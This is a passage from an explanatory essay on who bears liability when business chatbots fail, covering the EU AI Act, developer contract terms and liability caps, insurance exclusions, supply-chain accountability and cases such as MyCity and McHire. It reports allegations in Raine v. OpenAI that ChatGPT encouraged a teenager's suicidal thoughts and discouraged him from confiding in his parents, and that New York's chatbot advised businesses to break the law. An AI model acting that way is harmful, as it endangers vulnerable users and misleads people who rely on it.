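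China distinguishes less between developers and deployers. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. A developer that sells access to its model and a company that builds a public chatbot on that access are therefore both responsible for the output, as producers of online content. A company that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. A business that rents its model would have to get its supplier to do the retraining. BSA objects to duties like this, which a company cannot carry out by itself.

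China's approach at least makes the supplier visible. In January 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that its local offices had registered 105 applications in 2024 that called another company's approved model. It told such services to display the model's name and filing number. A passenger in Europe learns from the Article 50 notice that the chatbot is an AI, but not whose model it uses. The comparison has limits, because China's rules largely serve to control illegal and politically sensitive content, and regulators there probably give little attention to a wrong answer about refunds.

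### How well the duties fit a service chatbot

Most of the AI Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and few service chatbots are high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system qualifies under the Act's list of sensitive uses only if its intended purpose matches one of them. Answering questions about refunds matches none of them. So although the vendor must tell Tarn Air's passengers that they are talking to an AI, no duty in the table requires the AI to get the refund rule right. The airline knows the rule best, but it has to do little more than support its staff's understanding of AI.

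Supporters can reply that this is deliberate, because consumer law already forbids misleading customers and making every shop write a risk assessment for its chatbot would be wasteful. That answer is reasonable for refunds but less satisfactory for the bear, which could seriously harm a child. The bear would be high-risk only if its AI counted as a safety component or as the product itself, and EU toy rules required an outside body to assess it. Even then, the duties would not start until August 2028.

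Gardhouse and colleagues raise a different objection, that the Act is written for stable systems and clearly separated roles. It is a poor fit for agents that choose their tools while they run. The Act works well when one company holds several roles, since the company takes on the duties of each. It works less well when two companies share one role, as Tarn Air and its vendor may do, or when a business changes role without noticing, as the airline would if its personnel department started using the chatbot. The Commission could fix some of this with better guidance, for example by stating whether a system prompt counts as a modification.

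The larger gap is that fines don't compensate the people harmed. A passenger who never saw a notice can complain to the national authority, which can fine the vendor, but the passenger gets none of the money. Fines from the AI Office go to the EU's general budget. Supporters can point out that a broken duty may still help someone who sues. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches safety rules meant to prevent the injury in question. That could help the child with the bear, but not a passenger who lost a refund.

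The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which BSA cites as a precedent, divides duties by role and also lets people claim compensation. A company that only handles data for another is liable if it breaks its own duties or ignores its client's lawful instructions. If both companies are responsible, the injured person can recover the full amount from either, as under the Product Liability Directive. The AI Act has no equivalent right to compensation, but legislators could add one without changing any of the duties in the table.

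## The case for dividing losses by contract and insurance

A law can determine which company must pay an injured customer, but contracts usually determine how much that company can recover from its suppliers. On a fourth view, lawmakers should let the companies decide how to divide the loss among themselves. Tarn Air knows how many passengers ask about refunds and what a wrong answer costs, and its vendor knows how often the search tool returns the wrong page. A legislator writing one rule for airlines, clinics and toy companies doesn't have this information.

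The companies can then put a price on the risk. Suppose the chatbot has a 2% chance each year of making a mistake that costs the airline $400,000, an average loss of $8,000 a year. If the vendor can prevent the mistake for $5,000, both companies gain when the vendor takes on the risk for an extra $6,500. If an airline employee can prevent it for $3,000 by checking the documents, the airline does better to keep the risk and pay the vendor less. A rule that always put the loss on the vendor would make the airline pay higher fees for protection it could provide more cheaply itself. Either company can insure against a loss too large for it to absorb.

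### What the contracts say

Most businesses rent a model on the developer's standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide Claude's answers "as is", with no promise that they are accurate. *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, says that OpenAI's current business agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, and summarises the agreement's liability cap. The other OpenAI terms in the table below come from the May 2025 version of the agreement and from OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026).

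Google Cloud offers customers two indemnities (promises to cover claims against them), one for the data used to train its models and one for the models' output. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces some of the exceptions. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes a warning about accuracy from the terms for Workspace, Google's office software. The last column covers IPsoft, the vendor that created the customer-service chatbot Amelia.

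| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | IPsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | No promise | No promise, but the service must broadly match its documentation | Workspace terms warn that output may be inaccurate | No promise |
| Most the supplier will pay | The customer's fees for the past 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Depends on the main cloud contract | Depends on the main contract |
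| Copyright claims against the customer | Covered without a cap, with exceptions | Covered without a cap, with exceptions | Covered for listed services, with exceptions | Not covered if they concern the chatbot's output |
| Claims over other harms | Not covered | Not covered | Outside the two AI indemnities | Depends on the main contract |
| Customer's duties | Check answers and warn users not to rely on facts without checking them | Judge whether answers are accurate and answer for everything done through its account | Use output responsibly | Review all answers and follow other suppliers' terms |
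| Right to suspend service | For security risks, suspected breaches, legal bars or a material rise in costs | For breaches, security emergencies or legal requirements | Depends on the main cloud contract | Depends on the main contract |

Caps like these are normal. State of AI cites March 2025 figures from the contract-data company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, in which 88% of AI suppliers capped their own liability. Only 33% covered customers against intellectual property claims, and 17% promised that the product would match its documentation.

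Developers accept the risk of copyright claims but not of wrong answers. Supporters of dividing losses by contract can point out that the developer chose the training data and can defend similar copyright suits for all its customers at once. But the developer has never seen an airline's refund policy, which determines whether the chatbot's answer about a refund is right. So to some extent the contracts assign each risk to the company that knows more about it, and the companies agreed to this without a law requiring it.

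The protection may not reach the deployer, though. If a photographer sues Tarn Air over something its chatbot produced, Anthropic's promise covers only its own customer, the vendor. A vendor with terms like IPsoft's gives the airline no such promise. Even the vendor may get little protection, because Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining Claude's output with other companies' content or technology, which business chatbots do routinely. Google Cloud covers Gemini and several of its other models, but its list of covered models doesn't include Claude, which it also sells.

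Anthropic also requires its customers to tell users not to rely on a chatbot's factual statements without checking them. Such a warning might have helped Air Canada in *Moffatt*, but an airline that tells passengers to check every answer gives them little reason to use the chatbot.

Both developers can suspend a customer. Anthropic may do so even if the customer has done nothing wrong, for example when a supplier cuts Anthropic off, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. If that happened during a storm, Tarn Air would have to pay for extra phone staff itself.

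#### Claims that come back down the chain

Customers also indemnify developers. Anthropic's customers must defend it against other people's claims related to what the customers or their users put into the model, and pay any judgment. The liability cap doesn't apply to this promise. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement goes further, covering any claim related to the customer's application. ConductAtlas describes a similar clause in OpenAI's current terms and says it covers OpenAI's legal costs.

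Suppose the parents of the child with the talking bear sue the developer instead of the toy company. Because the child's messages are input and the bear is the toy company's application, the developer could demand that the toy company pay the developer's legal fees and any damages. Anthropic's clause doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law. This exception doesn't mention ordinary carelessness, so the two companies might argue for years over whether it covers a badly trained model.

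Contract clauses that let developers pass on their liability are a serious problem for people who want to hold developers responsible. A court could order a developer to pay, and the developer could then pass the bill to a much smaller company that could not retrain the model. A law meant to change developers' behaviour would have to restrict these clauses as well.

### Dividing a $400,000 loss

Suppose that for a month Tarn Air's chatbot promises $400 to passengers who aren't entitled to it. A thousand of them turn down other offers because of the promise, and the airline owes them $400,000. Its contract with its vendor caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, which is $60,000. The model developer promises nothing about accuracy.

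Under the cap, Tarn Air can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor, so the airline bears at least $340,000, or 85% of the loss. It may bear the whole loss, because to recover anything it must show that the vendor broke the contract or was careless. That will be hard if the chatbot was repeating an old policy that the airline had left in its document store.

Changing one term at a time moves the loss around. These figures assume that the vendor was at fault and that everyone pays as much as their contract requires:

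| Change to the terms | Airline bears | Vendor bears | Developer bears | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $340,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The cap rises to three times the annual fees | $220,000 | $180,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The vendor promises to cover all claims over wrong answers | $0 | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The contract excludes indirect losses, and the passengers' claims count as indirect | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
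| The developer guarantees accuracy to the vendor | $340,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $0 |
| The airline buys insurance that pays up to $250,000 after the first $50,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $250,000 |

In the insured case, the airline has a loss of $340,000 after the vendor pays. The airline bears the first $50,000, the insurer pays the next $250,000, and the airline bears the remaining $40,000.

A guarantee from the developer saves the vendor its $60,000 but doesn't help the airline, because the vendor's cap still limits what the airline can recover. The exclusion of indirect losses can matter more than the cap. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude them, and a vendor with a similar clause could argue that money owed to passengers is an indirect result of the chatbot's mistake. Courts often disagree about where direct losses end, so a business that negotiates only the size of the cap may still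 be unable to recover what it owes its customers.

Tripling the cap exposes the vendor to another $120,000, which at a 2% chance per year costs it $2,400 on average, or 4% of its fee. But the vendor sells the same search tool to other businesses, and one bad update could affect all of them in the same week. If it has 200 customers like Tarn Air and each loses $400,000, the total is $80 million, while the vendor earns $12 million a year from them. It would owe at most $12 million under the original cap and up to $36 million under the tripled one. The average cost is the same whether the failures come one at a time or all together, but only simultaneous failures can bankrupt the vendor. Even a promise of unlimited compensation would be worth little to the airline if the vendor couldn't pay it.

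### Terms for the end user

End users accept terms too, usually by clicking a button. Anthropic's terms for people who use Claude directly make them responsible for all activity under their accounts. OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and require them to supervise the agents appropriately. On this reasoning, a user who breaks the terms should bear the resulting loss.

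The argument is convincing when the user deceives the chatbot. If a passenger uploads a forged medical certificate and the chatbot issues a refund, the passenger can hardly object when Tarn Air takes the money back. The argument is much less convincing when the user breaks a rule in a document that few people read, or when someone else is harmed. The intruders who tricked Meta's support tool presumably broke Instagram's terms, but that did not help the people whose accounts they took.

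#### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI has used the argument in a lawsuit over a boy's death. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam died by suicide that April, aged 16. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, they believe that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents.

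In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product. Its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was designed to work.

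The defence has several legal weaknesses. Under product liability law, manufacturers are generally expected to allow for foreseeable misuse, and a company that writes a rule against discussing self-harm has evidently foreseen that some users will discuss it. California also lets minors cancel most contracts. Adam's parents are suing partly over their own loss, and they may never have accepted the agreement.

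OpenAI can still use the facts behind the alleged breach without relying on the contract. If Adam got around a safeguard, that is evidence of how well the safeguard worked and what caused his death. California juries can also divide fault between a company and the person harmed, which reduces the damages but doesn't necessarily eliminate them. The terms would then be one piece of evidence among many and wouldn't by themselves determine who pays.

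The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined it with 11 other suits against OpenAI, which OpenAI supported and Matthew Raine opposed. The order also paused all 12 until the court system assigned one judge to run them together. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that by July there were about two dozen suits, and that the families' lawyers told the judge there could soon be 50 or more. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still appointing the families' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The court probably won't rule soon on whether the terms protect OpenAI.

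The developer would find the defence harder to use when another company rents its model. Adam used ChatGPT directly, so he had an account with OpenAI. A child who talks to the bear has no account with the model's developer, and the parents have probably accepted only the toy company's terms. The developer would have to rely on the toy company to have passed on the developer's rules.

### How insurers treat chatbot losses

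For several years, most business insurance policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI. Insurers paid for AI-related losses under ordinary policies, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). That began to change in the United States in January 2026, when Verisk, whose standard wording most American liability insurers use as a starting point, published optional clauses that exclude generative AI.

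The clauses modify commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
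- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, so a business would lose cover if its chatbot defamed a competitor but keep it if someone got hurt.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and completed work, which a toy company may need.

The bear's manufacturer could therefore lose its cover for the worst harm its product might cause. Tarn Air's $400,000 loss involved no injury or property damage, so a general liability policy probably wouldn't have paid even without the new clauses. The airline would need errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial losses that a business causes by mistakes in its services. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through those policies too, and that most clients haven't checked for them.

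The phrase "arising out of" could cause a lot of trouble. Suppose Tarn Air's chatbot sends a passenger to the wrong gate, and the passenger slips on a wet floor there. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, since the passenger would otherwise have been elsewhere. The airline would argue that the wet floor caused the injury. Lyons expects the new exclusions to produce a generation of such disputes. John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, warns of "real confusion and uncertainty" if the exclusions are broad (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

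It is not clear how many businesses have lost cover. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the Verisk clauses, probably as a prelude to adopting them. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, who says that many companies have already lost cover and that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, so she has some interest in insurers worrying about those risks. Businesses whose policies don't mention AI are also at risk, because the insurer may dispute a claim. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the market as split, with no clear standard.

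Insurers have good reason to be careful. Insurance works best when losses are independent, because the premiums of the many customers who had no loss that year can pay for the few who did. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line that passes an entire run of faulty goods, turning one mistake into thousands of identical claims. The vendor with 200 customers has the same problem. If the same model runs behind thousands of chatbots, an insurer that covers many of them could face all the claims at once, and it has little history for estimating how often that will happen.

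Some insurers sell specialist cover instead. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies for losses from AI errors, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests the customer's system first, and the policy pays only if the system later performs worse than it did in the test. If a chatbot was right 95% of the time in the test and still is, it could give an expensive wrong answer without triggering a payment. This cover suits a deployer whose supplier has replaced the model with a worse one, but it is less useful against errors that were already expected.

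Supporters can point to insurance for computer hacking, which went through the same stages. Twenty years ago insurers found that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses that nobody had priced. They excluded those losses, and a large market in separate cyber insurance followed, as Lyons recounts. AI cover may well develop the same way, but until it does, a deployer that agrees to a low cap on its vendor's liability may be left with a loss it can't insure.

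### People who signed nothing

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Anthropic's liability cap applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability, but only between Anthropic and its customer. If a defective model injures a child, the cap doesn't limit what the child can recover from Anthropic.

Supporters mostly accept this. They want contracts to settle only who bears the loss after the injured person has been paid. That works as long as the deployer can pay. If the clinic or toy company goes bankrupt, its contracts with its suppliers won't help the family much, because its only remaining asset may be a capped claim against the vendor. The family would have to sue the vendor or developer directly, and would need a law that lets them. Compulsory insurance could fill part of this gap, as it does for car accidents, but a government can hardly require every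 deployer to buy cover that insurers are withdrawing.

People who did click "accept" have some protection as well. EU law lets courts disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts that the consumer had no chance to negotiate, and in Britain a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. ConductAtlas notes that European and British consumer law may also limit clauses that make consumers cover a company's losses. So Tarn Air couldn't rely on a term in its app that made passengers responsible for all the chatbot's mistakes.

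Businesses get much less of this protection, because the law tends to assume they can look after themselves. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for American customers, doesn't let a company escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, but a cap on liability for an ordinary mistake usually stands.

### Terms that few customers negotiate

The assumption that businesses can look after themselves is doubtful for a small deployer. A customer accepts Anthropic's standard terms by using the service, and Anthropic can change them on 30 days' notice. Courts often read an unclear clause against the company that wrote it, but under these terms neither side counts as the drafter, so the customer loses that advantage. A ten-person clinic could look for another supplier, but a few developers dominate the market, and OpenAI's liability cap is much the same as Anthropic's.

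Large customers can negotiate for better terms. A company that spends $50 million a year on Claude can ask for a higher cap or a promise about reliability, and the standard terms allow signed changes. A vendor that buys for hundreds of clinics might also have enough bargaining power to negotiate, though it has little reason to pass better terms on to the clinics unless they ask. Supporters can add that standard terms aren't necessarily bad. Negotiating every $60,000 contract would cost both sides a lot in lawyers' fees, and a clinic may sensibly prefer a low price with a low cap.

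The clinic can make that choice only if it knows roughly how often the chatbot will be wrong and what the mistakes will cost. The 2% used for Tarn Air was invented, and few deployers could replace it with a measured figure. The developer doesn't promise any level of accuracy, and the vendor may not publish its error rate. Even many insurers, whose business is pricing risk, are declining to price this one. The case for leaving losses to contracts depends on companies knowing their own risks. In 2026, a large vendor with years of chat logs probably knows them, but the clinic that signs its terms probably doesn't.

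## The case that long supply chains leave no one accountable

Duties, contracts and lawsuits depend on someone working out which company did what. Some researchers doubt that this is possible for many AI products, because so many companies share the work and each sees only a small part of it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives the fullest version of this argument. It treats accountability as a procedure in which a company explains its conduct to a body that can impose consequences, such as a court or regulator, and the procedure fails if that body calls the wrong company.

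Their argument starts from how companies divide the work. In one of their illustrations, an app sends data through several AI services, and the same cloud company hosts the app, hosts one of the AI services and supplies AI to another cloud company. All these companies help to produce the result, but they needn't have planned it together or even know about each other. The chain can also change with each use. One service may detect a face in a video and pass the image to a second, which identifies the person and may trigger a third to raise an alarm. An investigator may be able to reconstruct the full chain only after something has gone wrong.

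Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see along its supply chain its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the companies one step beyond them. Tarn Air knows its vendor and can probably find out that the vendor rents Claude through Amazon, but is unlikely to know who labelled the data for the vendor's toxicity filter. Anthropic, in turn, may not know that Tarn Air exists. Because each company sees only part of the chain, Cobbe and colleagues doubt that risk assessments, which laws such as the AI Act rely on, can work well here. Reed and colleagues add that a supplier may keep a known risk confidential, may not realise it has created one, or may supply a part that becomes risky only in combination with another supplier's.

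The companies are also unequal. A clinic may depend on its AI supplier for its whole booking service, while the supplier hardly depends on the clinic. Cobbe and colleagues argue that large suppliers use this position to keep control of their technology and disclaim liability for what it does. EU data protection law can make the imbalance worse, because it usually gives the customer the main responsibility and assumes that the supplier follows the customer's instructions, even though a ten-person clinic can't really instruct Google. Suppliers can also move work such as data labelling to countries with weaker privacy or labour laws.

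A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes two separate problems. The division of work and the constant changes make it hard to find the cause of a harm. The concentration of supply may also make some companies "too big to fail", so that regulators hesitate to punish them even when the cause is clear.

Cobbe and colleagues qualify their argument by accepting that a single company will sometimes be the right one to pursue, and that many suppliers in a chain have no meaningful effect on the outcome. *No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and lists nine conditions, including gaps between organisations, under which AI accountability "cannot be achieved".

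Part of the 2023 argument is out of date because the final AI Act gives model developers duties of their own. Cobbe and colleagues had criticised the draft Act for putting production duties on downstream companies that couldn't carry them out, while the developer might have none. The argument also rests on how AI services and their contracts work, so it shows that injured people could find no one to answer for the harm, but not how often that happens.

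### Many hands and moral crumple zones

The worry is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers. She identified four barriers to accountability: many people build a system, developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without being liable for it (recounted in Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022, which Nissenbaum coauthored).

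Cobbe and colleagues think the last barrier to accountability has grown. In the 1990s, a software company sold a disk and lost much of its control over how the buyer used it. A developer that rents out a model keeps far more power to prevent harm, which makes its disclaimers of liability harder to defend.

Thompson's later work, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), suggests that many hands are less of an obstacle than they seem. Thompson points out that it may be impossible to say who caused an oil spill's environmental damage, but much easier to say who skipped the usual safety precautions on the well. Similarly, a chatbot's misleading answers to passengers have a dozen causes, but the failure to delete last year's refund policy may have only one or two. Thompson also proposes naming particular people in advance to watch for faults in how an organisation works, so that everyone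 knows whom to blame if they fail to. Tarn Air and its vendor could each name such a person, though neither company could appoint one at Anthropic.

People inside AI companies often think dealing with harm is someone else's job. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Many thought they lacked the power, ability or responsibility to address the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. They generally acknowledged that harms existed but thought others in the supply chain, almost always outside their own team, should deal with them. Modular software encourages this because an engineer can finish one part without knowing what the other parts do. Some engineers worked directly with a client on a prototype but never learned what the client later did with it.

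The interviews explain how a fault can get past many people without anyone stopping it. But 27 engineers can't represent the whole industry, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT made these questions prominent. An engineer's view of the job also doesn't settle what the employer is responsible for. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares AI companies with Nike, which at first disclaimed responsibility for sweatshops because subcontractors ran them. Public pressure later led Nike to set standards for those factories.

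Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had tolerated faulty filters for weeks and the control room's design had misled the operators.

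A business that requires a human to approve each chatbot reply could create the same situation. Suppose a Tarn Air employee has 20 seconds to approve a draft and can't see which document it came from. If the draft is wrong, the airline can blame the employee, who had even less useful information than the operators at Three Mile Island. The idea applies less well to the airline. Tarn Air may not understand the model, but it chose the chatbot, set the 20-second limit and keeps the savings.

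### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The city's technology office ran it, using Microsoft's Azure AI services. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. It told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords that they didn't have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, and shops that they could refuse cash.

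It was easy to find out who was responsible, because the chatbot was on the city's website under the city's name. The mayor, Eric Adams, admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that new technology has to be used in the real world before its problems can be fixed. Microsoft said it was working with the city to improve the answers. The city also warned users on the website that the chatbot could make mistakes and that they shouldn't treat its answers as legal advice.

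The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said he would shut it down to save money.

The city completed the first half of the procedure in Cobbe and colleagues' definition by giving an account of itself within days, but it faced few of the consequences that make up the second half. The city could have fined a shop owner for following its chatbot's advice, and American courts rarely excuse someone from a law because an official misstated it. The length of the supply chain explains little of this. The public statements didn't establish whether the model, the search tool or the city's documents had caused the errors, but the city could have switched the chatbot off without knowing the cause.

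### Paradox.ai and McDonald's job applicants

Many people who apply for jobs at McDonald's deal with Olivia, a chatbot that asks for their contact details and guides them through the application. The vendor Paradox.ai built Olivia and ran McHire, the recruitment site that most McDonald's franchisees used. In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, logged in through a page for Paradox's staff by using "123456" as both the username and the password. They then found that changing the applicant number in a request gave them another applicant's chat and contact details. By Carroll's account, the numbers ran up to about 64 million.

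The researchers couldn't find a public contact for reporting security problems, so they emailed whoever they could. They reached both companies on June 30. The password stopped working that evening, and Paradox reported the next day that it had fixed the flaw. McDonald's told Wired it was disappointed by an "unacceptable vulnerability" at an outside supplier, while Paradox's chief legal officer said, "We own this." Paradox also said the researchers had seen only five applicants' personal details and that nobody else had used the account.

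An applicant could hardly have worked out alone who was responsible. The restaurant often belongs to a franchisee, the brand belongs to McDonald's, and the data was held by a supplier that many applicants had never heard of and none had chosen. But McDonald's and the supplier both responded within about a day, and the supplier admitted fault. The developer of the underlying model was not involved, since the flaw lay in ordinary web software and a forgotten test account. McDonald's could have found the password problem with a routine security test, so naming the supplier probably should not have been enough to clear McDonald's of responsibility.

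Neither case fits the claim that nobody can be found to answer for a chatbot, but both may be unusual, because journalists and researchers could test the systems from outside and the organisations involved were well known. An untraceable chatbot error that costs one person $80 is unlikely to make the news.

### Proposed remedies

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that regulators ask four questions about each risk: what information each company can provide, who has the best incentive to deal with the risk, who is best placed to do so, and how far contracts can settle the rest.

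Much of Brown's advice is about getting information past the accountability horizon. A deployer that finds a fault should be able to report it up the chain, as programmers report software bugs, and a developer that changes or retires a model should tell everyone who relies on it. Companies should also keep a dated copy of the system from when a harm occurred. If Tarn Air's vendor had kept the model version, the prompt and the retrieved documents, it could rerun the passenger's question without the old policy and see whether the chatbot still gave the wrong answer.

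Brown accepts that information doesn't help unless somebody acts on it, and that a small deployer can rarely negotiate a contract that makes a large supplier act. Regulators would therefore need penalties as well as disclosure rules. Brown was writing mainly for British regulators, who may struggle to enforce such rules against developers abroad.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, start with what the injured party needs: recourse to stop the harm, repair to correct it, reparation to compensate for it, and prevention to keep it from happening. If Tarn Air's chatbot wrongly cancels a booking, the airline might switch off its cancellation tool, restore the passenger's seat, pay for a missed hotel night, and test the tool before using it again. Each response must be achievable, and the companies involved must agree to it or be forced to provide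 it.

Their main example is a hypothetical hospital. A supplier updates a model that transcribes doctors' speech, and the new version is slightly worse at medical terms spoken in certain accents. The errors enter patients' records, where another company's model uses them to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The sepsis model starts missing dangerous cases, and its maker may not even know that the transcription company exists. The hospital's options depend on who owns what:

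| Market | Stopping the harm | Fixing the fault | Getting compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company supplies the whole system | The hospital can leave, but at high cost | The supplier can trace the fault but sets its own priorities | The hospital can sue, but sees little of the system's inner workings |
| One company supplies all the models, and another supplies the records system | The hospital may have to give up both models | The records company may spot the change, but the model supplier may not act until many customers complain | The hospital can sue, but has little bargaining power |
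| Many independent companies compete | The hospital can switch sepsis models, but the new one may rely on the same transcriptions | Perhaps nobody can test the models together | The hospital can demand good terms, but may be unable to prove who was at fault |

A shorter chain isn't always better for the customer. A single supplier can find the fault more easily, but it also has more power to ignore complaints. The example is a thought experiment, not based on interviews or fieldwork, so it is more useful for deciding what to check in a real market than for predicting what will happen there.

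### How cars, food and medicines compare

Other industries have long supply chains too. A car contains thousands of parts from hundreds of companies, and a medicine may be made in one country from ingredients produced in two others. The law makes a company in the chain compensate an injured customer, without requiring the customer to trace the fault, and then lets that company try to recover the money from whoever supplied the faulty part or ingredient.

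American law took a large step toward holding manufacturers accountable to people they hadn't sold to directly in 1916, in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* A wheel on Donald MacPherson's car had collapsed and injured him. Another company had made the wheel and a dealer had sold him the car, so Buick argued that it owed him nothing. New York's highest court disagreed and held, as Brown recounts, that Buick could not sell a car without simple tests of its parts, since neither the buyer nor the dealer had any real insight into how it was made. Modern product liability goes further. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that everyone in the chain of sale can be liable to the injured person, and the court lets them sort out who finally pays.

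Food law addresses the accountability horizon. Since 2005, every food business in the EU has had to record which companies supplied it and which it supplied. No business sees the whole chain, but when people fall ill, inspectors can follow the records from one company to the next. Investigators could trace chatbot replies the same way if each company involved recorded its part in every reply, as Salesforce already does to some extent with its audit trail.

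Several features said to set AI apart therefore don't weaken the comparison much. Drivers have never heard of most of the companies that supplied parts for their cars, and lettuce also crosses borders. AI models are also not the only products that nobody fully understands. Doctors have prescribed some medicines for decades without knowing exactly how they work, and a patient can still show that a drug caused an injury by comparing people who took it with people who didn't. A developer can run a model thousands of times with and without a suspect instruction to test whether it caused an error.

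Other differences matter more. Wang and colleagues point out that the rules for component makers depend on a court being able to tell the component from the finished product. A court can do this with a brake fitted to a car, but fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it may be impossible to say afterwards which company produced a given behaviour. This is a serious problem for a toy company that has fine-tuned its bear's model, but less so for Tarn Air, whose vendor sends instructions to a rented model without altering it. An expert could test that model and the instructions separately.

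Chatbots also change more easily than cars. A carmaker can keep a faulty brake and show it to a court years later, but a developer may retire a model within months. And there is no general test for a bad answer. Lettuce contaminated with harmful bacteria is unsafe in every restaurant, but "you can claim within 90 days" may be true at one airline and false at another. Wang and colleagues compare the developer, which can't foresee every use of its model, to a telephone maker, whom nobody holds liable for crimes planned by phone. The analogy is weaker when the developer can monitor how customers use its model and cut them off.

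Despite these differences, the law can still make the deployer answer first. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation using the AI primarily responsible, but would also give its suppliers duties for the risks they create. It is harder for the deployer to recover the money from its suppliers. A carmaker is often larger than the company that makes its wheels and can insist on good terms, but a liability cap like the one in Tarn Air's contract leaves the deployer with most of the loss. A small restaurant that buys bad lettuce from a huge supplier is in a similar position, except that its sick customers can usually sue the supplier directly, while a passenger who has only lost money usually can't sue the airline's supplier.

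## Who controls what the chatbot says

Both the developer that trains a model and the company that deploys it influence every reply the chatbot gives. People who want to hold deployers responsible assume that a company like Tarn Air can steer what its chatbot tells passengers, while those who want to hold developers responsible assume that training determines most of what it says. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules on which instructions their models should follow when a business and a user want different things.

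### How developers rank instructions

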